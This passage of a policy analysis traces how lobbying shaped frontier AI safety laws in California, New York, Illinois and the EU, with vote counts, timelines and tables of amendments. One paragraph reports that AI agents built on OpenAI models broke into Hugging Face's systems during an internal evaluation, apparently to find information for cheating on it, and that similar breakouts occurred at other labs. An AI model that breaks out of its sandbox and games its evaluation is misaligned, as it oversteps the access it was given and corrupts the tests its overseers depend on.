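Several of the 13 closely match the July letter from CalChamber's coalition. Legislators removed contractors from the definition of an employee, as the coalition wanted. The coalition also objected to the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered, and legislators gave the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. It wanted exemptions for publicly available information, federal government operations and harms to which a model made no material contribution, and the final text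 includes all three. The coalition also got summaries in place of detailed disclosures, and a defense for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

Other cuts are harder to trace. The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, but the coalition had no reason to ask for this because it objected to judging developers by size at all. Its July 12 letter could not have mentioned the audits, which were added to the bill four days later. The main evidence for these cuts is the staff's general remark about opposition, which names nobody. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Newsom's office may have wanted some of the changes too, and Wiener needed his signature.

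The coalition did not get everything it asked for. It wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, but the final law gives no such period. It also failed to stop the requirement for quarterly reports on in-house use, and in September it still complained that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

### The votes and the signature

The September amendments were so extensive that the bill had to return to the privacy committee. At that hearing, which CalMatters (2025) transcribed, Bauer-Kahan allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes each. The committee approved the bill 12–1 on September 11, the Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 on September 13.

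The Assembly had passed SB 1047 by a much narrower 48–16. In the Senate, however, eight members voted against SB 53, almost as many as the nine who had opposed SB 1047, even though SB 53 was milder. None of those eight had voted no in May, when SB 53 had no frontier-safety rules. Some may have opposed any state law on frontier safety.

Newsom signed the bill after holding it for six days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that he presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

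### Why no late campaign followed

Wiener may have prevented a repeat of 2024 by bargaining with opponents he already knew. The associations' letters partly support this. In 2024 CalChamber had told legislators that SB 1047 could not be fixed. In July 2025 its coalition wrote that it expected amendments to solve its problems with SB 53, and in September it thanked Wiener for some amendments and asked for more. The expert group's report also helped keep the dispute on particular clauses, because both sides argued from it. The coalition based many of its objections on places where SB 53 departed from the report.

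Another possibility is that the opponents had already won most of what they wanted. Anthropic praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure where SB 1047 had imposed technical mandates. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, made a similar point in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

The rule d × q × L > C shows why a milder bill would quiet companies more than associations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SB 53 would cost a developer $2 million. A campaign that cuts the bill's chance of passing by a fifth is then worth at most $400,000, even if the bill is otherwise certain to pass. If the campaign costs $500,000, the developer stays quiet however likely the bill is to pass. A trade association that can achieve the same for $50,000 acts once the chance of passage exceeds 12.5 percent. The lists from 2025 roughly fit this pattern, with associations on record and most of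 their members absent.

The seven weeks after July 16 help separate the two explanations. The bill then contained audits and a maximum fine ten times the final one, so opponents had not yet won. If the bill's mildness were the whole explanation, the tougher text should have drawn opposition from some investors or developers. The lists gained only three more associations, and legislators cut the audits and the fine before the floor votes, which is consistent with bargaining. This test is weak, though, because the audits would not have started until 2030 and few companies had reason for alarm in August. The veto seems to explain most of the quiet, and bargaining seems to explain why the July additions did not end it.

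Short notice is a weaker explanation. Andreessen Horowitz published its open letter against SB 1047 about 138 days after that bill was introduced, while Newsom signed SB 53 only 83 days after its frontier text appeared. But by 2025 the firm knew the subject and the senator, and the associations had needed only four days to respond.

### The first year

The law's main duties took effect in January 2026. In February, Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an article on a small website, reported an allegation that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model high-risk under its own safety plan, then disputed the critics' reading of what the plan required. The allegation is unproven, but it suggests that letting companies write their own plans has a further weakness, since they can argue afterward about what the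 plans meant.

A more serious test came on July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI revealed five days later that the attackers were agents built on two of its own models, which had acted in unexpected ways during an internal evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on the evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

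California officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The enacted law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The July 2025 draft also counted damage to property, including intangible property, so it might have covered the attack. Staff had listed the narrower incident categories among the concessions to opponents, and this cut has had the most visible consequence so far.

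A second cut to the bill mattered within weeks. In August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. The July 2025 draft would have required a developer to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed such a threshold. OpenAI made both events public anyway, so the state still learned of them, but a less forthcoming company could have kept quiet.

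Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. This is plausible because the bill's penalties applied to theft and property damage as well as injury. But its safety duties targeted much larger harms, and because it was vetoed, no court will interpret it.

After the attack, OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, publicly called for a stronger SB 53. On September 4, Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to form a voluntary safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

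In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 was a critical first step, but that California still had to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure it received enough information about serious incidents. They are well informed but not neutral, because co-author Cuéllar led the expert group and has since joined Anthropic.

Outsiders can't yet tell how well companies are complying, and state lawmakers told Mission Local that this was "unclear" to them too. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish their first anonymized summaries of incident and whistleblower reports by January 1, 2027. The Department of Technology's first advice on whether to change the law's definitions is due the same day.

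## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, almost four weeks before Wiener put safety rules into California's SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it 190 days later, on condition that legislators replace most of the text with California's. In May 2026, Illinois legislators copied the two laws in SB 315 and added the independent audits that California had dropped. Opponents won their biggest concessions in New York after the Legislature voted. In Illinois, they objected within days but lost every vote, and OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill.

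### The bill New York passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025). An AI industry super PAC later spent money attacking Bores's run for Congress.

The central rule of the RAISE Act, as the New York Senate passed it, went further than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) explains. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban. Developers also had to adopt a safety protocol and safeguards, review the protocol every year and disclose safety incidents.

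New York's senators approved the RAISE Act almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Interested parties had probably negotiated over the text by then, because the Senate passed it as S6953B, and the B marks a second round of amendments.

Those opponents are harder to identify. The sponsors' press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), claimed victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Gounardes also accused "tech and venture capital" of trying to write their own safety law. Both statements come from the winning side, and neither shows how much of the lobbying took place before June 12. The clearest sign of influence came after that date, when Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after industry lobbying, as Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to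 regulate AI safety*.

### How a New York governor can rewrite a bill

New York's governor has more time and more options than California's. The state constitution gives her 10 days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, or 30 days if the Legislature has adjourned. But it does not say when legislators must send her the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. By a long-standing agreement, they usually wait until she asks for it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that a governor can leave a particularly controversial bill until the end of the year. Hochul did this with a ban on non-compete agreements, which legislators passed in June 2023 and she vetoed that December.

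The governor can also negotiate the text through "chapter amendments", which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes. She proposes changes to the bill to its sponsors and legislative leaders. If they agree, she signs the original bill, and legislators pass a second bill with the changes the following year. If they refuse, she can veto the original, so the sponsors have to choose between a weaker law and probably no law. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) noted that Hochul had actively used this process instead of vetoing bills.

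This gives late opponents an unusually good opening. A company that wants different wording can ask the governor after every vote is over, without having to persuade a committee and with no public hearing on the new text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the passed bill would cost a developer $20 million and a milder rewrite $4 million. A $500,000 campaign that makes the rewrite 10 percentage points more likely would save the developer $1.6 million on average, before the campaign's cost. The developer can also wait to pay for the campaign until the bill has passed.

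The delay also helped Hochul's side. On June 12, SB 53 contained no frontier-safety rules to copy. By December it was law in the most populous state, and people who wanted a weaker RAISE Act could present their request as a call for consistency between the two states.

### The December deal

Hochul opened the negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated this as her best offer. Legislators at first refused it, but the two sides reached a deal in time for her to sign on December 19.

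| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Depends on what a model cost to train | Depends on the developer's revenue |
| Dangerous models | Developer may not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer has to give a warning in its safety plan |
| Safety plan | Developer must publish it before releasing a model | Developer must publish it and describe its measures in detail, but not necessarily before release |
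| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including threats the developer believes are imminent | Within 72 hours, including incidents the developer reasonably believes have happened |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New office | None | An AI office in the Department of Financial Services |

The fine amounts come from Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*, and the change to the publication rule from IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

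The sponsors improved on Hochul's offer. She had proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents, but legislators restored the 72-hour deadline and extended reporting to incidents that a developer reasonably believes have occurred. They also got the new office, which Gounardes said had broader authority than anything in California. He called the result the strongest law in the country.

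That was a fair claim in December 2025, but the Legislature had passed a much stronger bill in June. The sponsors lost the release ban and the coverage rule they wanted, and the maximum fine was cut by 90%. City & State New York pointed out that some AI companies raise billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese developers tend to have lower revenue too. A revenue threshold exempts such companies. The trade associations had made the same complaint about SB 53, so they can't have thought this part of the deal was well drafted, even if it suited their members.

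Lobbying may not be the only reason for the rewrite. President Trump had just issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. If the governor expected a fight with the federal government, she had some reason to match the law California had already enacted. But that doesn't explain why she also offered a longer reporting deadline than the Legislature wanted, unless she thought matching California mattered more than any single clause.

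As agreed, legislators introduced the amending bill on January 6, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and New York had adopted it by early April. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists law firms' notes on the final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. From that date, large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The new office will receive the reports and publish a yearly assessment of the developers.

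### How late was the lobbying in New York?

The timing share is a poor guide here. New York's two-year session began on January 8, 2025, so legislators had the bill for at most 155 days before the June 12 vote. Hochul then took 190 days to act on it. An opponent who stayed silent until the Legislature had finished would have a share of about 0.45 or less. In California, an opponent of SB 1047 who did the same would have a share of 0.87. Both would have skipped every committee and floor vote, but the New York opponent looks early because the governor took so long.

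Of the explanations for late opposition, the ease of lobbying a single final decision-maker best fits the RAISE Act. Hochul could veto the bill, had half a year to listen, and, unlike Newsom, could give opponents part of what they wanted.

A low chance of passage is a weaker explanation, since a bill that wins a near-unanimous vote was probably never in much danger of failing. Private lobbying before June is also possible, and the two rounds of amendments hint at it.

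### OpenAI and Anthropic back different bills in Illinois

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed Illinois's first version of a frontier AI law on February 3, 2026. The bill, *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), closely followed California's law, down to a public computing resource called ILCompute. A Senate subcommittee discussed it on April 9 with several other AI bills.

One of those was SB 3444, which Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described as an initiative of OpenAI. Under the bill, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that Anthropic opposed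 the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which combined safety plans with child protection rules. Law professors told Munis that SB 3444 set a very low bar. OpenAI said its approach reduced serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses.

SB 3444 is close to what Wilson called client politics. It would have protected a few developers from lawsuits, and the cost would have fallen on future victims, who could not yet know they would be harmed. Wilson expected such bills to meet little organized resistance, but a rival developer opposed this one. Senators sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*.

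Trade associations also got involved early. At the April 9 hearing, Jarrett Catlin of TechNet warned that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier". *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that industry groups asked legislators to leave AI to the federal government or, if they did act, to mirror other states' laws. OpenAI told senators the same month that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction. Legislators followed the advice to mirror other states' laws.

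### Sixteen days to pass SB 315

Edly-Allen moved her proposal into a different bill. SB 315 had been in the Senate since January 2025 as a technical change to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. On May 11, 2026, she filed an amendment that replaced the bill's whole text. The House passed the bill 16 days later.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that SB 315 met little resistance. The Senate Executive Committee approved successive amendments 13–0 on May 13 and May 20, and the full Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21. Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, then took it through the House, where a committee approved it 12–0 and the full chamber passed it 110–0. All five senators who voted no were Republicans, but the Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored the bill.

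The table gives two timing shares, one counted from SB 3312 in February and one from the new text of SB 315. Both periods end on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill.

| Who | Position | Date (2026) | Share from February 3 | Share from May 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Warned against separate Illinois rules | April 9 | 0.42 | Before the text |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Testified in support | By May 20 | 0.69 at most | 0.16 at most |
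| American Innovators Network | Objected to the audits | By May 22 | 0.71 at most | 0.20 at most |
| NetChoice | Testified against | May 26 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| CCIA | Asked for a veto | By June 5 | 0.80 at most | 0.45 at most |

The second share is fairer for most of these groups because they mainly objected to the audits, and the official summary of SB 3312 doesn't mention any. Counting from SB 315's formal introduction in January 2025 would be misleading, because a group that spoke on May 20, nine days after the text appeared, would have a share of 0.91.

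### The audit requirement

Under SB 315, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance, starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law sets requirements for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest and for publishing the results. The rest of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law and the same fines as New York's.

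Davis Wright Tremaine found that neither of the other two states requires audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also found no equivalent requirement in New York, but Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies.

Critics' best argument was that nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. NetChoice (2026) told House members that frontier models had no recognized audit standards, certified auditors or established methods. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained that the first draft would have let his next-door neighbor be an auditor. Legislators then specified who could do the audits and what they had to cover, and delayed them until 2028. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models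 advances*, traced that week's amendments to requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The amendments addressed Curran's objection better than NetChoice's, because the delay gives auditors time to develop standards but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. The objection was weak because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford a lawyer. Kudon replied that $500 million would not be much money as the industry grew. That may prove true, but a company with that much revenue would still not be a small startup.

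The audit is also limited to testing whether a company followed its own safety plan, which bothered the bill's supporters. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something dangerous.

### Why opposition in Illinois was weak

OpenAI and Anthropic openly supported SB 315. Explaining OpenAI's support, Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, said that state laws like Illinois's were helping to create a "de facto nationwide approach" in the absence of federal action, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). OpenAI argued in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states could build a national standard by passing laws that mirrored one another.

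Compliance costs support this explanation. A developer that already has to write a safety plan for California and New York can reuse most of it in Illinois, so a similar law there adds little cost, while different rules would add much more. OpenAI therefore had more to gain from steering Illinois toward the existing template than from fighting the bill.

The audits complicate this account. Kudon complained, correctly, that they broke the principle of three states following the same framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, 2026) still described the state laws as an "emerging patchwork". If developers had cared only about uniformity, they would likely have opposed the bill until the audits were removed. They probably accepted the audits because they were more than a year away and would test companies only against their own plans. Anthropic had also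 helped to amend the text.

Support from developers may have mattered more than the timing of the opposition. California's legislators cut the audits from SB 53 while most large developers stayed off the record. In Illinois, two of the companies that would have to pay for audits testified for the bill. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) lists NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress as opponents. Some of their other members may have relied on them to object, as large developers did in 2024.

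The speed of the process probably hurt opponents too. Sixteen days was too short for a public campaign like the one investors ran against SB 1047, although the associations needed only a few days to state their case.

Opponents had one more chance because Illinois's governor can use an amendatory veto, which sends a bill back to legislators with specific changes. On June 2, NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (Bos, 2026) asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike the audit section. Three days later, CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) also asked for a veto because of the audits. Like Hochul, Pritzker could have demanded a weaker text after the votes, but he signed the bill with the audits intact. Anthropic's representatives attended the ceremony.

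## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before any US state had a frontier AI law. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, contained no rules for the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Legislators added them over the next two and a half years, and France, Germany and Italy tried to remove most of the binding parts about three weeks before the final deal. Most opponents reacted quickly once there was a rule to oppose, though nearly all of them look late when measured from the 2021 proposal.

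### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 national governments meet, each adopt their own version. Negotiators from the three institutions then work out one text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result.

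No single official can veto an EU law the way a governor can veto a state bill. The Council usually needs 15 governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population to pass a law, and four governments can block it if they represent more than 35 percent. France, Germany and Italy have almost half the population, so they need only one more government to block a law.

Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each. The chair, or presidency, writes compromise texts, and several of these changed the treatment of general-purpose AI.

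| Date | Text | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | Outside the law unless someone puts it to a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Covered if it may serve high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Covered, but the Commission works out the details later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Direct duties on all "foundation models" |
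| December 2023 | Final agreement | Light duties on all models, heavier ones on the most capable |

The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and policing. A model that can do almost anything has no particular use, so it did not fit this scheme. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, cited minutes showing that the Commission had seen no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, which has obtained many useful documents but campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its conclusions need some caution.

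The first Council text on general-purpose AI models, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), proposed excluding such models from the rules. Six months later France reversed that position, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The French government therefore helped create the kind of rule it later fought.

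### US companies lobby first

Google objected before France had circulated its draft. In April 2022 Marian Croak, a Google vice president, argued at a Google-sponsored Politico event that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules. Google privately made the same argument to the Commission in July. In September BSA, the software association that later opposed SB 1047, organized a letter against the new proposals, and the US government sent the Council's presidency an unofficial paper with similar complaints. Microsoft wrote to the presidency that autumn.

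OpenAI also lobbied the EU, asking it in a seven-page paper from September 2022 to keep the company's models out of the high-risk category, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*. The public did not find out until June 2023, when Perrigo (2023) reported it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*. A month before the story came out, Altman had urged the US Congress to license the most powerful AI systems.

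The companies mostly argued that the duties should fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use. A developer can't foresee every use, but a small firm that builds hiring software on another company's model can't inspect or repair that model. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology businesses, advised its members not to sign BSA's letter because it saw no benefit for small firms. In the EU, unlike in California, many ordinary businesses had a direct commercial interest in regulating the developers.

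In December 2022, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the Council postponed the difficult question of which high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose AI. It told the Commission to decide at least a year and a half later.

### Parliament's text and the executives' letter

In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings about AI that month, the most of any month that year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Parliament then dropped the idea and created a separate category for foundation models. The text it adopted in June required their developers to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It also required developers of generative models to summarize the copyrighted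 material they had trained on.

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings about AI between members of Parliament and outside groups from January to mid-October 2023. Two thirds were with companies or trade associations, and 225 took place before the June vote. After the vote, lobbyists turned to the Commission, where meetings peaked in June and July. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

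These counts are incomplete because most members of Parliament did not yet have to report their meetings for much of that year, and Council diplomats did not have to report theirs at all. Even so, the counts show that lobbyists followed the text from one institution to the next, which makes it hard to argue that companies had not noticed the bill.

On June 30, 16 days after Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives published an open letter. The signatories included the heads of Renault and Siemens, a Heineken director and Meta's Yann LeCun, according to Fortune (2023). In the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, they complained that Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". They predicted that innovative companies would leave and that Europe would fall behind the US in productivity.

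Some developers also threatened to leave. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not, then withdrew the threat. Stanford researchers found that most developers did not meet Parliament's proposed requirements, so the companies had reason to worry about the cost of complying.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

Two small European companies had more influence in the last months than their size would suggest. One was Mistral, a French developer founded in spring 2023, which raised €105 million within weeks. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, who had also helped start the executives' letter. While in office, O had said that "we need more regulation" of AI. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two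 months after its founding, when it had few employees.

Aleph Alpha, a German developer with money from SAP and Bosch, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the EU should regulate applications rather than models, and German ministers took the same position. They may have reached it independently, since the 2021 proposal followed the same approach, but the company had unusual access to them.

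According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), negotiators had held four trilogues by October and were moving toward two tiers of rules, with extra duties for the most capable models. Microsoft already knew about this four days before the first public report, when it asked in a paper dated October 13 that the rules cover only the most capable models. Google wanted negotiators to reject the upper tier.

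In November, France and Germany asked for the foundation-model rules to be withdrawn, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of the negotiators, told IAPP that on that day he would have given the Act at most a 10 percent chance of passing.

France, Germany and Italy then set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which leaked around November 18. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation". The mandatory part was a model card, a short document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. The three governments wanted no penalties at first, but if developers repeatedly broke their codes of conduct, the EU could study the failures and then create a system of sanctions. They also opposed having two tiers.

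Their main argument was that the risk comes from using AI, not from the technology itself. Ng made much the same argument against SB 1047 a year later, and neither version covers thefts or laboratory accidents.

Supporters of binding rules responded quickly. On November 28, AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would make it a historic failure. The next day, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one, as ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reports. Baracchi Bonvicini (2023) argued in an opinion article that the three governments were serving non-European interests, and cited the European Digital SME Alliance and its 45,000 business members. Mistral and Aleph Alpha said they were defending European companies, but they built models, whereas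 most small firms would only use them.

### What the December agreement kept

The negotiators reached a deal on December 8 after about 36 hours of talks. In a peer-reviewed study, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe general-purpose AI as one of the most controversial subjects of the negotiations. The table compares the deal with earlier texts, including the Spanish presidency's draft from ten days earlier (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023).

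| | Parliament, June | Three governments, November 18 | Presidency, November 28 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on all covered models | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks; involve independent experts | Publish a model card | Evaluate and document the model; follow copyright law | Document the model; follow copyright law; summarize the training data |
| Upper tier | None based on capability | None | Above 10^26 operations, or at least 10,000 business users | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
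| Extra duties there | None | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | The same, plus evaluate the model |

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models. The term covers threats to public health and security as well as some slower social harms, so the upper tier is only partly a catastrophic-risk rule, though it is the closest thing to one in EU law.

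The three governments lost on the upper tier and on penalties. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The governments did better on how developers must comply. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, and negotiators dropped the broad risk duties that Parliament wanted for every foundation model. They also dropped the requirement to involve independent experts, which Microsoft had asked them to delete.

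Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that only transparency rules remained for most models, and counted GPT-4 as the only system above the threshold. But negotiators had lowered that threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in the last days of the talks, and the higher figure would probably have covered no existing model. The final deal was therefore weaker than Parliament's text on everyday harms such as discrimination, but tougher on the largest models than the November 28 draft.

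Open models also got an exemption. The leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from two days before the deal, contains an early version. Under the final Act, developers who publish their models freely are exempt from the documentation duties, though not the copyright ones, unless the model poses a systemic risk. This helped Mistral, which had released open models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder was also satisfied.

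The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that the large US companies had lobbied less toward the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Olson predicted the opposite, that the biggest members of a group carry most of the burden. The rule d × q × L > C helps explain the difference. Mistral had less money at stake than Microsoft or Google, but it could reach the French president easily, and French officials were more likely to listen to a French company.

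Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral in February 2024, and some Green members of Parliament asked whether the startup had been a front for Microsoft. The timing doesn't prove that it was, since Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

### Late opponents or a late text?

The table counts time from the Commission's proposal on April 21, 2021, to the Council's final approval on May 21, 2024. The last column gives the days since the text each group opposed, which was the French draft for Google and BSA and Parliament's position for the others.

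| Who | Public position | Date | Timing share | Days after the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Speech in Brussels debate on the Act | April 2022 | 0.33 at most | Before it |
| BSA | Letter to EU institutions | September 2022 | 0.47 at most | 140 at most |
| More than 150 executives | Open letter | June 30, 2023 | 0.71 | 16 |
| France, Germany and Italy | Leaked joint paper | About November 18, 2023 | 0.84 | 157 |

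The executives look late at 0.71, but they wrote 16 days after Parliament voted. Mistral could not have been early because it was founded two years after the proposal. A 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that EU institutions revised the law in response to a technological shift and created a new regime during the negotiations. If that is right, most of the opposition followed a late change in the text.

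OpenAI appeared to mobilize late because it lobbied in secret. The public learned of its lobbying at a share of 0.70, nine months after it had sent its paper. Anyone relying on newspapers would have concluded that the company started lobbying after ChatGPT's release.

The three governments were late by any measure. All of them had agreed to the Council's position in December 2022, and France had brought general-purpose AI into the draft. Measured up to the December 2023 deal, which settled the text, their timing share is 0.98. They were partly responding to the newer idea of an upper tier, which had become public about a month earlier, but they also rejected duties that Parliament had proposed in June 2023.

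Late opposition in the EU complicates the explanation that opponents come late because they can lobby one final decision-maker. The EU has no governor who can veto a bill, so by that explanation it should see less late opposition. In practice, a few national governments came close to having a veto, and companies needed to persuade only three of them. Ministers are also easier to reach in private than a committee that meets in public.

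### The Code of Practice

The Act set out the rules for general-purpose models in a few paragraphs and left the details to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write the code. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers and civil society groups, could comment on the drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts.

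Meta attacked the Code early. In a confidential early-2025 paper on the second draft, it complained of "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The campaign group and its partner LobbyControl concluded that large companies had weakened the Code through advantages built into the process, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The separate workshops support the claim of privileged access, but it is harder to show how much the workshops changed the text, since the experts also had to keep the Code within the limits of the Act.

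The Commission published the final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires their developers to assess four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The first three overlap heavily with California's definition of a catastrophe.

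OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Of these companies, only Meta rejected the safety chapter, which is aimed at catastrophic risks. Large Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign any part of the Code.

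Developers can choose whether to sign the code of practice, but they must meet the AI Act's obligations either way. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by some other means, which costs more and draws closer scrutiny. This is probably why some companies signed, including companies that had fought the rules.

### The calls for delay and the Digital Omnibus

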